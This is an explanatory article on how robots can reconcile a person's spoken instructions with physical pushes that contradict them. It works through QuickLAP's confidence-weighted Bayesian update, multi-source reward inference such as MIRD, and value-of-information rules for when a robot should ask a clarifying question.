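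In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. Three times, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time and no more than 26% in all, counting those they mentioned afterwards. Some gave reasons that fitted only the rejected face, while others described the face they had chosen. On average, their explanations were as confident and detailed as those for choices that had not been swapped.

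Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that participants noticed the swap but were too polite to say so. But *Restoring sight in choice blindness* argues from measurements of pupil size and behaviour that many people do detect the swap. It also suggests that someone with only a weak memory of their choice may accept the other face and find reasons for it.

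Both experiments concern explanations of past choices, whereas "Keep the coffee away from my laptop" states a goal. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know their own evaluations and plans better than observers do. A robot therefore has more reason to trust that sentence than a later explanation such as "I pushed the arm because the lid was shut". Choice blindness is more of a problem for a robot that takes silence as approval, since people may accept an outcome they did not choose. They might well overlook a route that passes slightly too close to the laptop, though few would overlook coffee on the keyboard.

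*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about goals. Participants made 100 choices between rental homes, or between films, that differed on nine attributes. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared the reports with weights estimated from the choices. These attribute weights are the same kind of quantity as a robot's feature weights.

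The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82 when those people were excluded. Observers who saw all of someone's choices, and were paid for accuracy, estimated that person's weights less accurately than the person did. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted an average correlation of only 0.44 for homes.

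People can often accurately state how much weight they give each attribute, at least when someone lists the attributes for them. Morris and colleagues also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, and participants had little reason to overstate what they cared about, as people may in surveys. Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. Neither participants' ratings of their self-insight nor any other trait the researchers measured reliably predicted accuracy, so a robot can't assume that a confident speaker is accurate.

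### Do current robots follow the words?

A person can state their goal perfectly and the robot may still do something else. Many recent robots use vision-language-action models, neural networks that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. Researchers have repeatedly found that the instruction's wording affects those movements less than it appears to.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) altered the instructions given to one such model, OpenVLA-OFT, and its performance barely changed. The model may have interpreted the new wording correctly, or it may not have been using the instructions. In *LangForce* (2026), a model trained on images alone succeeded on 44.6% of trials across 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8% for one that also received instructions. The test scenes resembled the training scenes so closely that the image was usually enough to identify the task.

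A high success rate is therefore poor evidence that a robot follows instructions. Better tests make the words and the scene point to different actions. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) ran such a test, and models followed the visual cue, although a change to their training encouraged them to follow the instruction. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) rearranged red and blue objects so that colour no longer predicted position. The model GR00T-N1.6 chose correctly every time when the instruction named a position, but only 5% of the time when it named a colour, where guessing would have scored 50%. The word "red" triggered a downward movement the robot had learned in training, wherever the red object now was.

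Newer models still show such habits. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found that π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 responded little to abstract rewording or to instructions naming an absent object. They responded strongly to an empty instruction and especially to directional language, so "go left" may work where a description of the goal does not. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), researchers moved the target object. π0.5 attended to the object in its new place, but the arm went to where the object had been during training. By blocking different routes from instruction to action inside the model, the researchers found that the habit tied to the instruction was overriding what the model had correctly seen.

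These failures can make a robot misinterpret a push. If it learned to carry cups across the middle of a table, it may carry one over the laptop whatever the coffee drinker says. When they push the arm away, they are repeating their instruction. If the robot treats its path as following the instruction, it will misclassify the push as a contradiction. One way to check whether the instruction affects the path is to run the model again on the same camera image with a different instruction. If the planned movement stays the same, the path doesn't reflect what the person said.

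## How can a robot combine words and touch that disagree?

The methods so far interpret one channel at a time. If the coffee drinker says "Keep the coffee away from my laptop" while pushing the arm towards the laptop, the robot has to make a single update from two conflicting inputs. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this case. It treats the sentence and the push as two pieces of evidence about the same feature weights, and uses Bayes' rule to decide how much each should count.

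The method is designed for words and pushes that complement each other. For example, a driver who steers a semi-autonomous car away from a traffic cone also moves it out of its lane, and saying "Stay far from the cones!" makes clear which change the driver wanted. But the formula also returns an answer when the words and the push disagree, so we can work out what a robot would learn from a contradiction.

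### Turning a sentence into numbers

QuickLAP passes the sentence to a language model, which first marks each feature with a 1 if the words concern it and a 0 otherwise. The model then proposes a shift for each feature weight, called μ (mu), with a confidence from 0 to 1. For "Stay away!", spoken near a cone and a puddle, it might mark both features and propose a small shift with moderate confidence. For "Stay away from cones", it would mark only the cone feature and propose a larger shift with high confidence. As before, the push supplies the feature change between the planned path and the bent one.

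The robot then looks for the most probable change in each weight, called d here. Three terms contribute to the logarithm of its probability:

- The push adds feature change × d, because people usually push towards paths they prefer.
- The prior subtracts precision × d² ÷ 2, because the robot expects a weight to stay near its old value. The precision is about 1 for features that the words concern and about a million for the rest.
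- The words subtract (μ − d)² ÷ (2 × variance), because the true change probably lies near the one the model proposed. The variance measures how far off that proposal might be, so high confidence means low variance.

Bayes' rule multiplies probabilities, so the logarithms add up. The best value of d is at the peak of the sum, where the slope is zero:

feature change − precision × d + (μ − d) ÷ variance = 0

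Solving for d gives the QuickLAP update:

d = (variance × feature change + μ) ÷ (precision × variance + 1)

The value of d is a weighted average of μ and feature change ÷ precision, which is what the robot would learn from the push alone. The lower the model's confidence in its proposal, the larger the variance and the closer d gets to the push-only value. At full confidence, the variance is zero and d equals μ.

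### A conflict over the laptop

Suppose the words give μ = +0.5 for clearance from the laptop, the push gives a feature change of −0.4, and the precision is 1. With a language variance of 0.1, the weight rises by (0.1 × −0.4 + 0.5) ÷ 1.1, or about 0.42. With a variance of 10, it falls by about 0.32. The sign flips at a variance of 1.25, where the two inputs cancel.

The variance comes from the model's stated confidence:

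variance = k² × ((1 − confidence) ÷ confidence)²

A tiny added constant prevents division by zero, and the designer chooses k. With k = 1:

| Stated confidence | Language variance | Change in the laptop's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.01 | +0.49 |
| 0.76 | 0.1 | +0.42 |
| 0.50 | 1 | +0.05 |
| 0.47 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 0.24 | 10 | −0.32 |
| 0.10 | 81 | −0.39 |

The person's words and push are the same in every row. Only the language model's confidence differs, and it determines whether the robot becomes more or less careful with the laptop. Near the confidence at which the change crosses zero, the designer's choice of k can reverse the result. At a confidence of 0.5, raising k from 1 to 1.2 turns a change of +0.05 into one of −0.03.

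One such conflict would not change the robot's route. A robot that starts with the careful person's weights, 1.5 for clearance and 1 for directness, goes around the laptop as long as the clearance weight stays above 0.5. At a confidence of 0.24, the robot would carry the cup across the keyboard after four identical conflicts. At 0.76, each conflict would make the robot more protective.

When the inputs cancel out, the robot carries on as if the person had neither spoken nor pushed. The disagreement also doesn't make the robot more uncertain about the weight. Its remaining variance is variance ÷ (precision × variance + 1), which contains neither μ nor the feature change. At the crossing point, the variance falls from 1 to 0.56, just as it would if the words and the push had agreed perfectly. QuickLAP doesn't store this number anyway, because it carries forward only its best estimate, like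 the push-only method.

The formula also has no confidence value for the push, so if the person's hand slipped, the robot can discount the push only by trusting the words more. Bobu and colleagues' method could address this because it shrinks an update when the robot's features explain a push poorly. If the robot counted only a quarter of the push in the laptop example, the crossing point would move from a variance of 1.25 to 5, and the weight would rise at any confidence above about 0.31.

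### How the words shape what the push can teach

The words determine which weights can change before confidence plays any role. A push across the laptop both lowers clearance and makes the route more direct. But the sentence mentions only the laptop, so the precision for directness is about a million and that weight hardly changes. If the person pushed because they were in a hurry, the robot will not learn that from this push.

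Abi Nader and colleagues also tried a simpler version in which the words only select features and the push determines how their weights change. This is the worst option when the two conflict. "Keep away from my laptop" would select clearance, and the push would then lower the clearance weight by the full 0.4, so the robot would learn the opposite of what the person said. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) proposes a similar division, in which spoken corrections add, generalise or remove features and demonstrations set the weights. This is sensible as long as the demonstration and the words agree on the direction of the change.

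To keep learning stable, QuickLAP limits the size of μ, the shift the language model proposes, to five times the size of the feature change. If someone says "keep away from my laptop" while pushing the cup straight up, clearance stays the same, so the limit is zero and the robot learns nothing about the laptop from the sentence. If they say it while pushing the cup towards the laptop, a harder push raises the limit, so the robot learns to protect the laptop more. Suppose the language model proposes a shift of +3 with a variance of 0.1. If the push lowers clearance by 0.1, the limit is 0.5 and the weight rises by 0.45. If the push lowers clearance by 0.4, the limit is 2 and the weight rises by 1.78.

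In practice, the push also affects how the language model interprets the words, because the prompt lists how the push changed every feature and what the weights were after an update from the push. This context often helps. When one participant in a driving study pronounced "cone" as "coin", the model interpreted the word correctly because there was a cone on the road and no coin. Without the context, the model misread vague phrases and the learned weights were much less accurate. In a conflict, though, the model may output a low confidence because the push contradicts the words. The formula then gives the push more influence, even though the push has already lowered the confidence. The confidence therefore can't be used to measure how reliable the words are on their own.

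### What the experiments tested

Abi Nader and colleagues began with simulated people whose true weights they knew. They measured error as the average squared difference between the true and learned weights, after rescaling both so that only their relative sizes mattered.

| Simulated scene | Pushes alone | Words only select features | Full QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm moving an object past an obstacle | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.044 |
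| Road with a cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 |
| Road with a cone and a puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 |
| Three lanes with a cone, a puddle and a car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 |
| Four lanes with several hazards | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 |

Compared with learning from pushes alone, QuickLAP reduced error by 70% and 87% on the two simplest roads, by 56% for the arm, and by only 23% and 35% on the roads with other cars. The improvement of over 70% that the researchers report therefore applies only to the two simplest roads. QuickLAP learned quickly on the roads, where its average error after one intervention was lower than that of the push-only method after four.

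A version without the push in its formula did about as well as the full method, with errors of 0.043 for the arm and 0.202 on the four-lane road. The language model's prompt still included the push, which seems to have been enough when the simulated speech was clear.

In the driving simulations, the person always steered away from the cone, and the phrases ranged from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone". The average error was 0.51 for pushes alone, 0.28 with the vaguest phrase added, and 0.17 with the most specific. These results are good evidence that words help a robot interpret an ambiguous push, but they don't show how it would handle a push that contradicts the words.

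In a pilot study, 12 expert users corrected a simulated arm with a hand controller while explaining their corrections aloud. Both versions that used language produced lower errors than pushes alone. Recording, transcribing and interpreting each remark took roughly three to six seconds, and the robot could spill the coffee on the keyboard in that time. QuickLAP can change what the robot does afterwards, but the robot needs another rule for how to respond during the push.

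In the main study, 15 non-experts sat at a steering wheel and each taught a simulated car in three ways, using a different road for each: with steering corrections alone, with the language part of the update alone, and with both. The combination produced significantly lower error than either method alone, and participants ranked it highest. They found it more understandable and collaborative than steering alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

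Unlike in the simulations, the physical input affected the update. When participants said things like "move to the right lane", which didn't match any single feature in the car's model, the update relied more on their steering.

One participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while steering towards it. Abi Nader and colleagues report that the confidence weighting balanced the two inputs and prevented the mistaken shift that the steering alone would have caused. This is the study's closest parallel to the coffee example, but it is a single incident. The researchers didn't measure how well the method handles contradictions, and they list this as a limitation.

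They could also tell that the steering was the mistake because they had shown every participant the correct behaviour beforehand, but nobody has shown the kitchen robot the right route. If the coffee drinker has closed the laptop and no longer minds, the push is right and the old instruction is out of date. QuickLAP would still make the same update as it did when the steering was wrong, if given the same numbers. It also assumes that preferences stay constant during an interaction, which rules out a change of mind.

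### Can the robot trust the model's confidence?

QuickLAP relies on the language model's stated confidence being meaningful, which Abi Nader and colleagues acknowledge they assumed and did not test. They used GPT-4o, an older model. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 newer models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. They scored each model by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. The two best models scored 0.103, about the same as the one person who took the test, but five of the 15 did worse than the random guesser.

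In an audit of question-answering systems, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence when it was right about 82% of the time. In the laptop conflict, with k = 1, that gap hardly matters, because the weight would rise by 0.50 instead of 0.46. The same 16-point error matters much more in the middle of the scale, where stating 0.56 instead of 0.40 would turn a fall of 0.12 into a rise of 0.16. The audit also found that the model gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90% or more. If it did the same with spoken corrections, the robot would follow the words over the push almost every time. The audit used questions with known answers, but there is no known answer for what the coffee drinker meant.

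*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) gets a confidence value by asking a model about an instruction ten times and combining the vote with graded scores for ambiguity, feasibility and risk. The vote alone was too coarse because it was often unanimous. In two of six model configurations, a robot that relied on the vote alone never carried out a clear instruction. *EarlyCommit* (2026) instead trains a model on unfinished instructions. When the words so far fit several objects, the training target divides the probability evenly among them, so the model learns to stay uncertain until the speaker narrows down the choice.

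A robot can also learn from experience how much to trust each channel. *Learning Multimodal Confidence for Intention Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) does this for speech, gesture and gaze, and keeps each channel's weight at 0.1 or higher. This approach suits someone whose speech is hard to recognise or whose hands shake. It is less useful for the coffee drinker, whose words may be reliable on one trip and out of date on the next.

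### Looking for an intention that fits both

QuickLAP looks for the best value of a single weight, and in the laptop conflict no value suits both the words and the push. A robot that considers more detailed intentions may find one that explains both. For example, in a demonstration in *HINT-Blimp*, a person wants to send a robot blimp to Goal 2, but an obstacle that only the person knows about blocks the direct path. They push the blimp towards Goal 1 and then say "go right". The push alone favours the wrong destination, and the command alone does not specify a path. Together they fit a curved path that starts towards Goal 1 and ends at Goal 2.

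The blimp can find this path because each of its hypotheses contains both a destination and a shape of path. It tracks them with a particle filter, a method that represents belief by a large set of competing hypotheses:

1. At the start, the filter divides the hypotheses among the possible destinations.
2. After a push, it compares the direction the blimp moved with the direction each hypothesis predicts. The closer the match, the more weight the hypothesis gets.
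3. After a spoken direction, it gives more weight to hypotheses whose destination lies that way. The others keep roughly the weight they had, so one command cannot rule a destination out.
4. It then draws a new set of hypotheses in proportion to their weights. Likely ones multiply, and unlikely ones may vanish.

In a made-up example of a conflict, the robot starts with 1,000 hypotheses, split equally between two destinations, Goal 1 and Goal 2. If a push fits Goal 1 seven times better than Goal 2, about 875 of the new hypotheses will be for Goal 1 and 125 for Goal 2. If "go right" then multiplies the weight of each Goal 2 hypothesis by 20, Goal 2 will have about 74% of the total weight.

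The fourth step risks eliminating a destination. After four such pushes in a row, Goal 2 would have less than one hypothesis on average. If it lost its last one, no later command could bring it back, because a hypothesis never changes its destination. The filter therefore keeps a minimum number of hypotheses for every destination. With a minimum of ten, the first "go right" would raise Goal 2 from 1% to 17%, and a second would raise it to 80%.

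In the trials with eight possible destinations, five people made 300 attempts, and in a third of these they could freely mix pushes and voice. With the mix, the blimp reached the right destination within five interactions in 86% of trials, more often than with voice alone. Most successes took two interactions. All five said they had settled on pushing first to give a rough direction, then speaking to choose among the remaining destinations.

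In a separate simulation, the researchers started the filter with 40% of its hypotheses on the destination farthest from the right one. The filter took an average of 1.88 interactions to settle on the right destination, compared with 1.75 when the hypotheses started evenly spread. A single clear cue can therefore overcome a bad initial guess. The minimum matters because, by the same logic, a single misleading cue can overturn a good guess.

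The blimp's mistakes also did little harm, because it flew towards its best guess after every cue and the person could watch and correct it up to five times. A robot carrying coffee over a keyboard may not get a second attempt. The participants in the 300 trials sincerely used pushes and words to convey one fixed destination, so the trials didn't include anyone who had changed their mind.

*OopsieRecover* (Bahety, Peri and colleagues, 2026) also looks for an explanation that fits both channels, and then checks it. When a robot arm is about to fail, a person takes control, fixes the problem and describes it, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, turns this into a rule with a condition for when it applies and a penalty for breaking it. The software then compares the rule with what happened. The rule must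 give a higher penalty to the robot's behaviour just before the takeover than to the person's movements, and it must already have applied before the person stepped in. If it fails either check, the model revises it.

The coffee drinker's words and push would probably fail the first check, because a rule to keep the cup away from the laptop would give the person's own movement a higher cost than the robot's. The model would then have to rewrite the rule until it fitted the movement. It might find the right exception, such as a closed lid, or a false one that happened to fit. If every allowed attempt failed, the system would keep the last version. The check can therefore detect a contradiction, but the system responds only by revising its interpretation of the words, even if the person's hand slipped.

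The method learned quickly from consistent corrections. In a simulated coffee-mug task, the robot succeeded 84% of the time after eight corrections, compared with 28% for a robot retrained directly on people's movements. On a real arm, the method completed an average of 61.0% of each task, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. From one correction, the robot learned a rule against hitting a coffee machine's steam handle, and it avoided the collision in all ten new scenes. None of these tests paired an explanation with a movement that contradicted it.

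### Translating pushes or letting people switch channels

Some systems translate pushes into text so that a language model can use them. In *Don't Yell at Your Robot* (Zhang, Shao and colleagues, 2024), a language model plans a robot's part in cooking a meal with a person. If the robot starts moving a pot towards the cutting board and the person pushes the arm towards the stove, the arm yields and the software estimates where the person is steering it. The software then finds the closest action on a fixed list, such as "place on the stove", and adds it to the history sent to the language model. The model repeated the corrected action in all 20 trials when the same situation came up again immediately, and in 80% of trials when it came up fifteen steps later.

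The translation keeps the destination but loses most of the rest. A push across the laptop towards the stove and a push around it would both become "place on the stove", so the part of the movement that contradicted the instruction would be lost. Zhang and colleagues' robot received no spoken instructions. If it had, the language model would have had to reconcile the instructions with the translated pushes in its text history, without an explicit formula like QuickLAP's for weighting them.

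The system in *TATIC* (Song, Liang and Zheng, 2026) keeps more of the push's meaning. It classifies pushes lasting about half a second to two seconds into five types: guide the path, yield more space, slow down, stop, or switch to another target. It also estimates details such as direction and speed. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed and false detections and has a maximum of 1, was 0.904. It most often confused "guide" and "yield", because people convey both by pushing sideways.

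These categories would help a robot recognize when words and touch don't conflict. A push that means "slow down" is compatible with an instruction to keep coffee away from a laptop, while one that means "switch target" may replace that instruction. In the coffee example, the most important distinction is between a push for more space and a push to guide the arm, which are also the two the system has the most trouble telling apart. If the person wants more space, the robot should widen its safety margin around them. If it treats the push as guidance instead, it will bend the path in that direction, possibly over the laptop.

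People can also choose the channel themselves. In *MOMO*, Knauer, Fiorini and colleagues (2026) built an industrial robot that people can adjust by touch, by voice or typed text, or on a screen. At a trade fair, they noticed that visitors used touch for small adjustments and voice for broader changes such as "avoid the red box". These observations were informal, with no counts, but they suggest another reason to be careful about apparent conflicts. Someone who says "avoid the box" and then nudges the arm slightly closer to it may only be adjusting the width of the detour.

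Knauer and colleagues give no rule for adjustments that contradict each other. A person can add points to the same stored path by touch or by voice, and the screen shows the new path next to the original. A person who notices that a push has undone an earlier instruction can move or delete the point before the robot runs the path again. That works in a factory, where an operator can inspect the path in advance, but someone with one hand on a moving arm is unlikely to be looking at a screen.

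## When should a robot stay uncertain or ask?

QuickLAP becomes more certain about a weight whether or not the words and the push agree. Krasheninnikov and colleagues argue that a conflict should leave the robot less certain than either source alone would, because the robot usually can't tell which of its models is wrong.

### Why multiplying the evidence fails

If Alice's words and choices are independent once her preferences are fixed, the robot can use Bayes' rule and multiply the probability of her words by the probability of her choices for each thing she might want. This works when the evidence is mild. The coffee drinker's sentence and push favoured opposite weights by the same modest margin, so multiplying their probabilities leaves even odds. Multiplying causes problems when both models give probabilities close to 0 or 1.

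Suppose Alice might want toast, cake or pasta, and the robot starts with no favourite:

| | Learned from her words | Learned from her choices | After multiplying and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toast | 98.999% | 0.001% | 8% |
| Cake | 0.001% | 98.999% | 8% |
| Pasta | 1% | 1% | 83% |

The robot concludes that Alice probably wants pasta, which she has neither asked for nor chosen. If each model had assigned 0.1% instead of 0.001% to the option it all but rules out, the probability of pasta would have been 5%. If only the model of her words had done so, the probability of cake would have been 90%, because the combined result favors the more confident model. The result depends on the very small probabilities in each model, and a wrong model is unlikely to get those right.

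More realistic models of human bias would help, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a perfect one. They look instead for a way to combine sources that still works when one model is wrong.

### A flight that neither source favours

Averaging the two sets of weights may not be safer, because the result can match neither what the person said nor what they did. In another of the paper's examples, an assistant has to book Alice a flight. She says she wants the shortest one, which gives a weight of −1 on each dollar and −9 on each hour. She has usually chosen cheap flights, which gives −9 on each dollar and −1 on each hour. The average is −5 on each dollar and −5 on each hour.

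| Flight | Score from her words | Score from her choices | Score from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 9 hours | −82 | **−18** | −50 |
| $2, 5 hours | −47 | −23 | **−35** |
| $6, 2 hours | −24 | −56 | −40 |
| $9, 1 hour | **−18** | −82 | −50 |

Her words imply that she wants the one-hour flight, and her choices imply that she wants the nine-hour flight. Averaging the two gives the five-hour flight, which neither source favours. An hour of her time is worth $9 according to her words and 11 cents according to her choices. The five-hour flight would suit her if she values an hour at between 25 cents and $1.33, and the two-hour flight if she values it at between $1.33 and $3, so any of the four flights could be the right one.

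If the assistant has to book immediately, the five-hour flight is a reasonable gamble, because it has the best expected score when the two sets of weights are equally likely. One standard method, however, makes the assistant too confident in what it believes afterwards. It treats each source as the truth plus bell-curve error with a variance of 1, so the combined belief centres on the average and has a variance of 0.5, however far apart the sources are. Here, each source's weight on cost is more than five standard deviations from that centre. The assistant is therefore almost sure that Alice's words and her choices are both wrong, and it has little reason to ask her. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have it keep all four flights in mind and check with Alice before booking.

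### Four requirements and a method

They want the combined belief to have four properties:

- **Every mixture of the sources stays possible.** Alice's words may be right about time while her choices are right about cost, so the robot should consider taking each weight from either source.
- **Intermediate trade-offs stay possible.** She may value an hour at $2, which is between what her words and her choices imply.
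- **Agreement counts.** If both sources would have the robot wash dishes with soap, it shouldn't need to ask about soap.
- **The sources stay balanced.** The behaviour that each source favours should be about equally likely, even if one source happens to use bigger numbers.

Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines the behaviour that the two sources lead to instead of combining their weights:

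1. Pick a random proportion, say 30%.
2. Simulate a set of runs in which the robot follows the weights from Alice's words 30% of the time and the weights from her choices the rest of the time.
3. Find the single reward function that best explains the whole set, as if one noisily rational person had produced it.
4. Repeat with new proportions. The resulting collection of reward functions is the robot's belief about what Alice wants.

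Each reward function in the collection reproduces the average features of its simulated runs, so the behaviour it leads to is always a blend of what the two sources would do. Judged by what Alice truly wants, the expected result of following any of these functions is therefore at least as good as that of following the worse source.

Averaging the weights offers no such protection. Suppose the one-hour and nine-hour flights include a checked bag, the five-hour flight doesn't, and the bag is all Alice cares about. Following either source would get her a bag by luck, but the averaged weights would leave her without one. MIRD would get her a bag, because both sources' flights include one. But if both sources led to flights without a bag, the guarantee wouldn't help her.

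MIRD also never chooses the five-hour flight, which might be the one Alice wants, because it blends one-hour and nine-hour bookings. A variant called MIRD-IF also simulates runs with mixed weights. Taking the cost weight from Alice's words and the time weight from her choices gives −1 and −1, which selects the five-hour flight. However, MIRD-IF puts less emphasis on agreement between her words and her choices.

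### Why the robot makes dough

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested these methods in a simulated kitchen. The robot can turn flour into dough, and dough into either cake or avocado toast. It can also turn flour straight into pasta. It can't reverse any of these steps.

To choose its next step, the robot uses a rule that protects its options:

score of an action = expected reward − λ × expected loss of future reward

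The second term measures how much worse the robot could later do, on average, across the reward functions it still considers possible. λ (lambda) sets how cautious the robot is. This version of the rule penalises only the next action, so the robot can start cooking and then stop before a step that would rule something out. Earlier versions penalised whole plans, so a robot might never start.

In one test, one source rewarded only toast and the other rewarded only cake. The best response was to make dough, which both dishes need, and then stop. A robot that added the two reward functions always made toast, because toast had the larger reward. Robots using MIRD or MIRD-IF made this mistake least often, but they sometimes did nothing because the reward functions they inferred occasionally gave dough a negative value.

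Another test shows that the more ways a robot allows for its sources to be wrong, the less it can do without more information. Both sources gave pasta a reward of 1, but one gave cake 3 and the other gave toast 3. With MIRD, the robot made dough, since neither source on its own would lead to pasta. With MIRD-IF, it left the flour alone, because both 3s might be mistakes and Alice might want pasta after all. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider making dough right if agreement between the sources matters most, and leaving the flour alone right if every mixture should stay possible.

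Too much doubt can stop a robot from taking an action that both sources favour. When both favoured cake, the bell-curve method still gave a 22% chance that Alice disliked it, so the robot didn't bake.

These tests used a tiny grid world and no people, so they show how the methods behave but not how often real sources conflict this way. They also didn't let the robot ask questions, although stopping at dough makes sense only if the robot expects to learn more. For the coffee robot, the equivalent of stopping at dough is holding the cup just short of the laptop. The robot can still go around the laptop or across it, but the person has to wait for their coffee.

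### When is a question worth asking?

A robot can ask whenever its evidence is unclear. Vanc, Skoviera and Stepanova (2024), in *Tell and show*, built a robot arm that takes commands through speech and hand gestures. The software gives each of nine actions a score from each channel, merges the scores, and lowers those of actions that don't suit the scene. It then sorts each action into one of three groups:

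| Result | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Clear | Executes the action |
| Unclear | Queries the person |
| Noise | Asks the person to repeat the command |

The software separates clear actions from unclear ones using entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread across the options. It sets the boundary at the average entropy of random scores, so an action counts as clear only if it stands out from noise. If several actions are clear, the robot asks which one the person meant. It can therefore ask instead of compromising when the person's words and physical input strongly indicate different actions.

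Three people each gave the robot 100 commands, and in 80 of them the speech and the gesture conflicted. For example, one might indicate putting a can in a drawer and the other pouring it in. The robot could work out the right command because a drawer can't hold liquid. Versions that ignored such context did much worse on conflicting commands. Under the heaviest simulated noise, the full system was right almost 76% of the time, compared with 24% for a version without context. Hand-tuned thresholds worked slightly better than the automatic one in simulation, but worse with real people.

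Context could resolve every conflict in these tests, but not the one in the coffee example, because the robot can carry the cup either way.

Entropy also ignores what is at stake. A better test is the value of information:

net value of a question = expected reward after the answer − expected reward of acting now − cost of asking

In the flight example, acting now earns −35 on average. After a truthful answer, the assistant would book the best flight and earn −18, so the question is worth asking if asking it lowers that by less than 17. If a one-hour flight for $1 became available, it would be best under either set of weights, so asking would gain nothing, even though the assistant would be just as uncertain about Alice.

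In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models estimate these quantities before deciding whether to ask. In one test, guessing an animal correctly earned 1 point and diagnosing a disease correctly earned 10. When the penalty for asking was low, their method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed confidence threshold. A fixed threshold requires the same confidence for both tasks, even though the diagnosis is worth ten times as many points. Across 20 combinations of task and question penalty, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18.

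Derner uses penalties for different mistakes to work out how confident a robot must be before it acts. Suppose the penalty is 5 for carrying out an ambiguous instruction and 1 for asking about a clear one. If the instruction is clear with probability p and otherwise ambiguous, the average penalty is 5 × (1 − p) for acting and p for asking. The robot should act only if p is above 5/6, or 83%. Doubling the penalty for asking lowers the threshold to 71%. If the instruction is instead either clear or unsafe, and the penalty for carrying out an unsafe one is 20, the threshold rises from 83% to 95%.

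In tests on written instructions, Derner's method carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions. But it asked questions about 29% of household instructions and immediately carried out only 72% of the clear ones. Language models that simply chose what to do asked questions about 23% and carried out 92% of the clear ones. An owner would notice the extra questions every day but would rarely, if ever, notice that an accident had been avoided.

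Asking first also matters less if the person can easily correct the robot afterwards. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, account for later corrections when calculating the value of asking. In a question-answering task where simulated users could correct a wrong answer, their assistant often calculated that asking first would add nothing. On household planning tasks without such corrections, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

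Correcting a robot with a push also takes little effort, so the coffee robot can act first when a mistake is easy to undo, such as setting the cup down on the wrong side of the table. It has more reason to ask before it carries the cup over the keyboard.

Even one question can help. In *MIGU*, Lu, Xiao and Hsu (2026) built a robot that interprets speech together with pointing and may ask one yes/no question. In one trial, it gave two bottles probabilities of 54% and 41%. Acting at once would probably have succeeded about half the time, whereas a question that told the bottles apart could make success nearly certain. Across eight tasks with three attempts each, allowing questions raised the number of successful plans from 20 (83.3%) to 22 (91.7%), which is weak evidence of how much asking helps.

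### What asking costs

All these calculations need a number for how much a question burdens the person, which depends on when the robot asks. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a system interrupted people as they worked at a computer. Interruptions mid-task made people slower, more anxious and more prone to error than interruptions at natural breaks. A conflict between words and touch usually arises mid-task, when the person already has a hand on the robot.

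People also differ in how much they mind being asked questions. In *EgoAsk* (2026), a study of teaching household robots where things belong, one participant found it pleasant to chat while tidying. Another had moved on to other objects while the system was still asking about the first. A third preferred to answer afterwards, somewhere comfortable, and a fourth wanted a way to pause the questions when busy. A robot could therefore yield to a push now, if yielding is safe, and ask later what it should do next time.

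The wording of a question affects whether the answer is useful. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) compared three ways of asking which object someone wanted. Its method picks the visual attribute that best separates the objects. When attributes tie, it uses the one people find easiest to remember, based on a survey of 1,200 people. Printed text and colour usually ranked highest, and size ranked lowest.

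| How the system chose its question | Correct object identified |
|---|---|
| Best attribute, with ties settled by the survey | 88.5% |
| A vision-language model asked freely | 79.4% |
| The model chose one attribute by itself | 73.7% |

The model may have caused some of the remaining errors by misinterpreting good answers, since success depended on both the person and the software. The researchers tested only one question per scene, so they don't know how well the system would recover from a wrong answer.

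For the coffee robot, "Shall I go across the laptop?" is a poor question, because someone who has changed their mind and someone avoiding an obstacle would both say yes. Asking "Just this once, or from now on?" would tell the robot which of the two it is. That question wouldn't help if the push was clumsy, and the robot would do better to ask whether the person wanted the cup lower.

### When the answer is another statement

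A clarifying question can help if the original instruction was incomplete or the person has changed their mind, but it may not help if what they say is unreliable, because the answer is more of the same kind of evidence. If Alice said "toast" to impress her friends and they are still in the room, she will probably say it again. A robot that treats her answer as independent evidence will count the same bias twice. Asking may also not help if she chooses cake in moments of weakness, because she could sincerely repeat that she wants toast and still reach for the cake.

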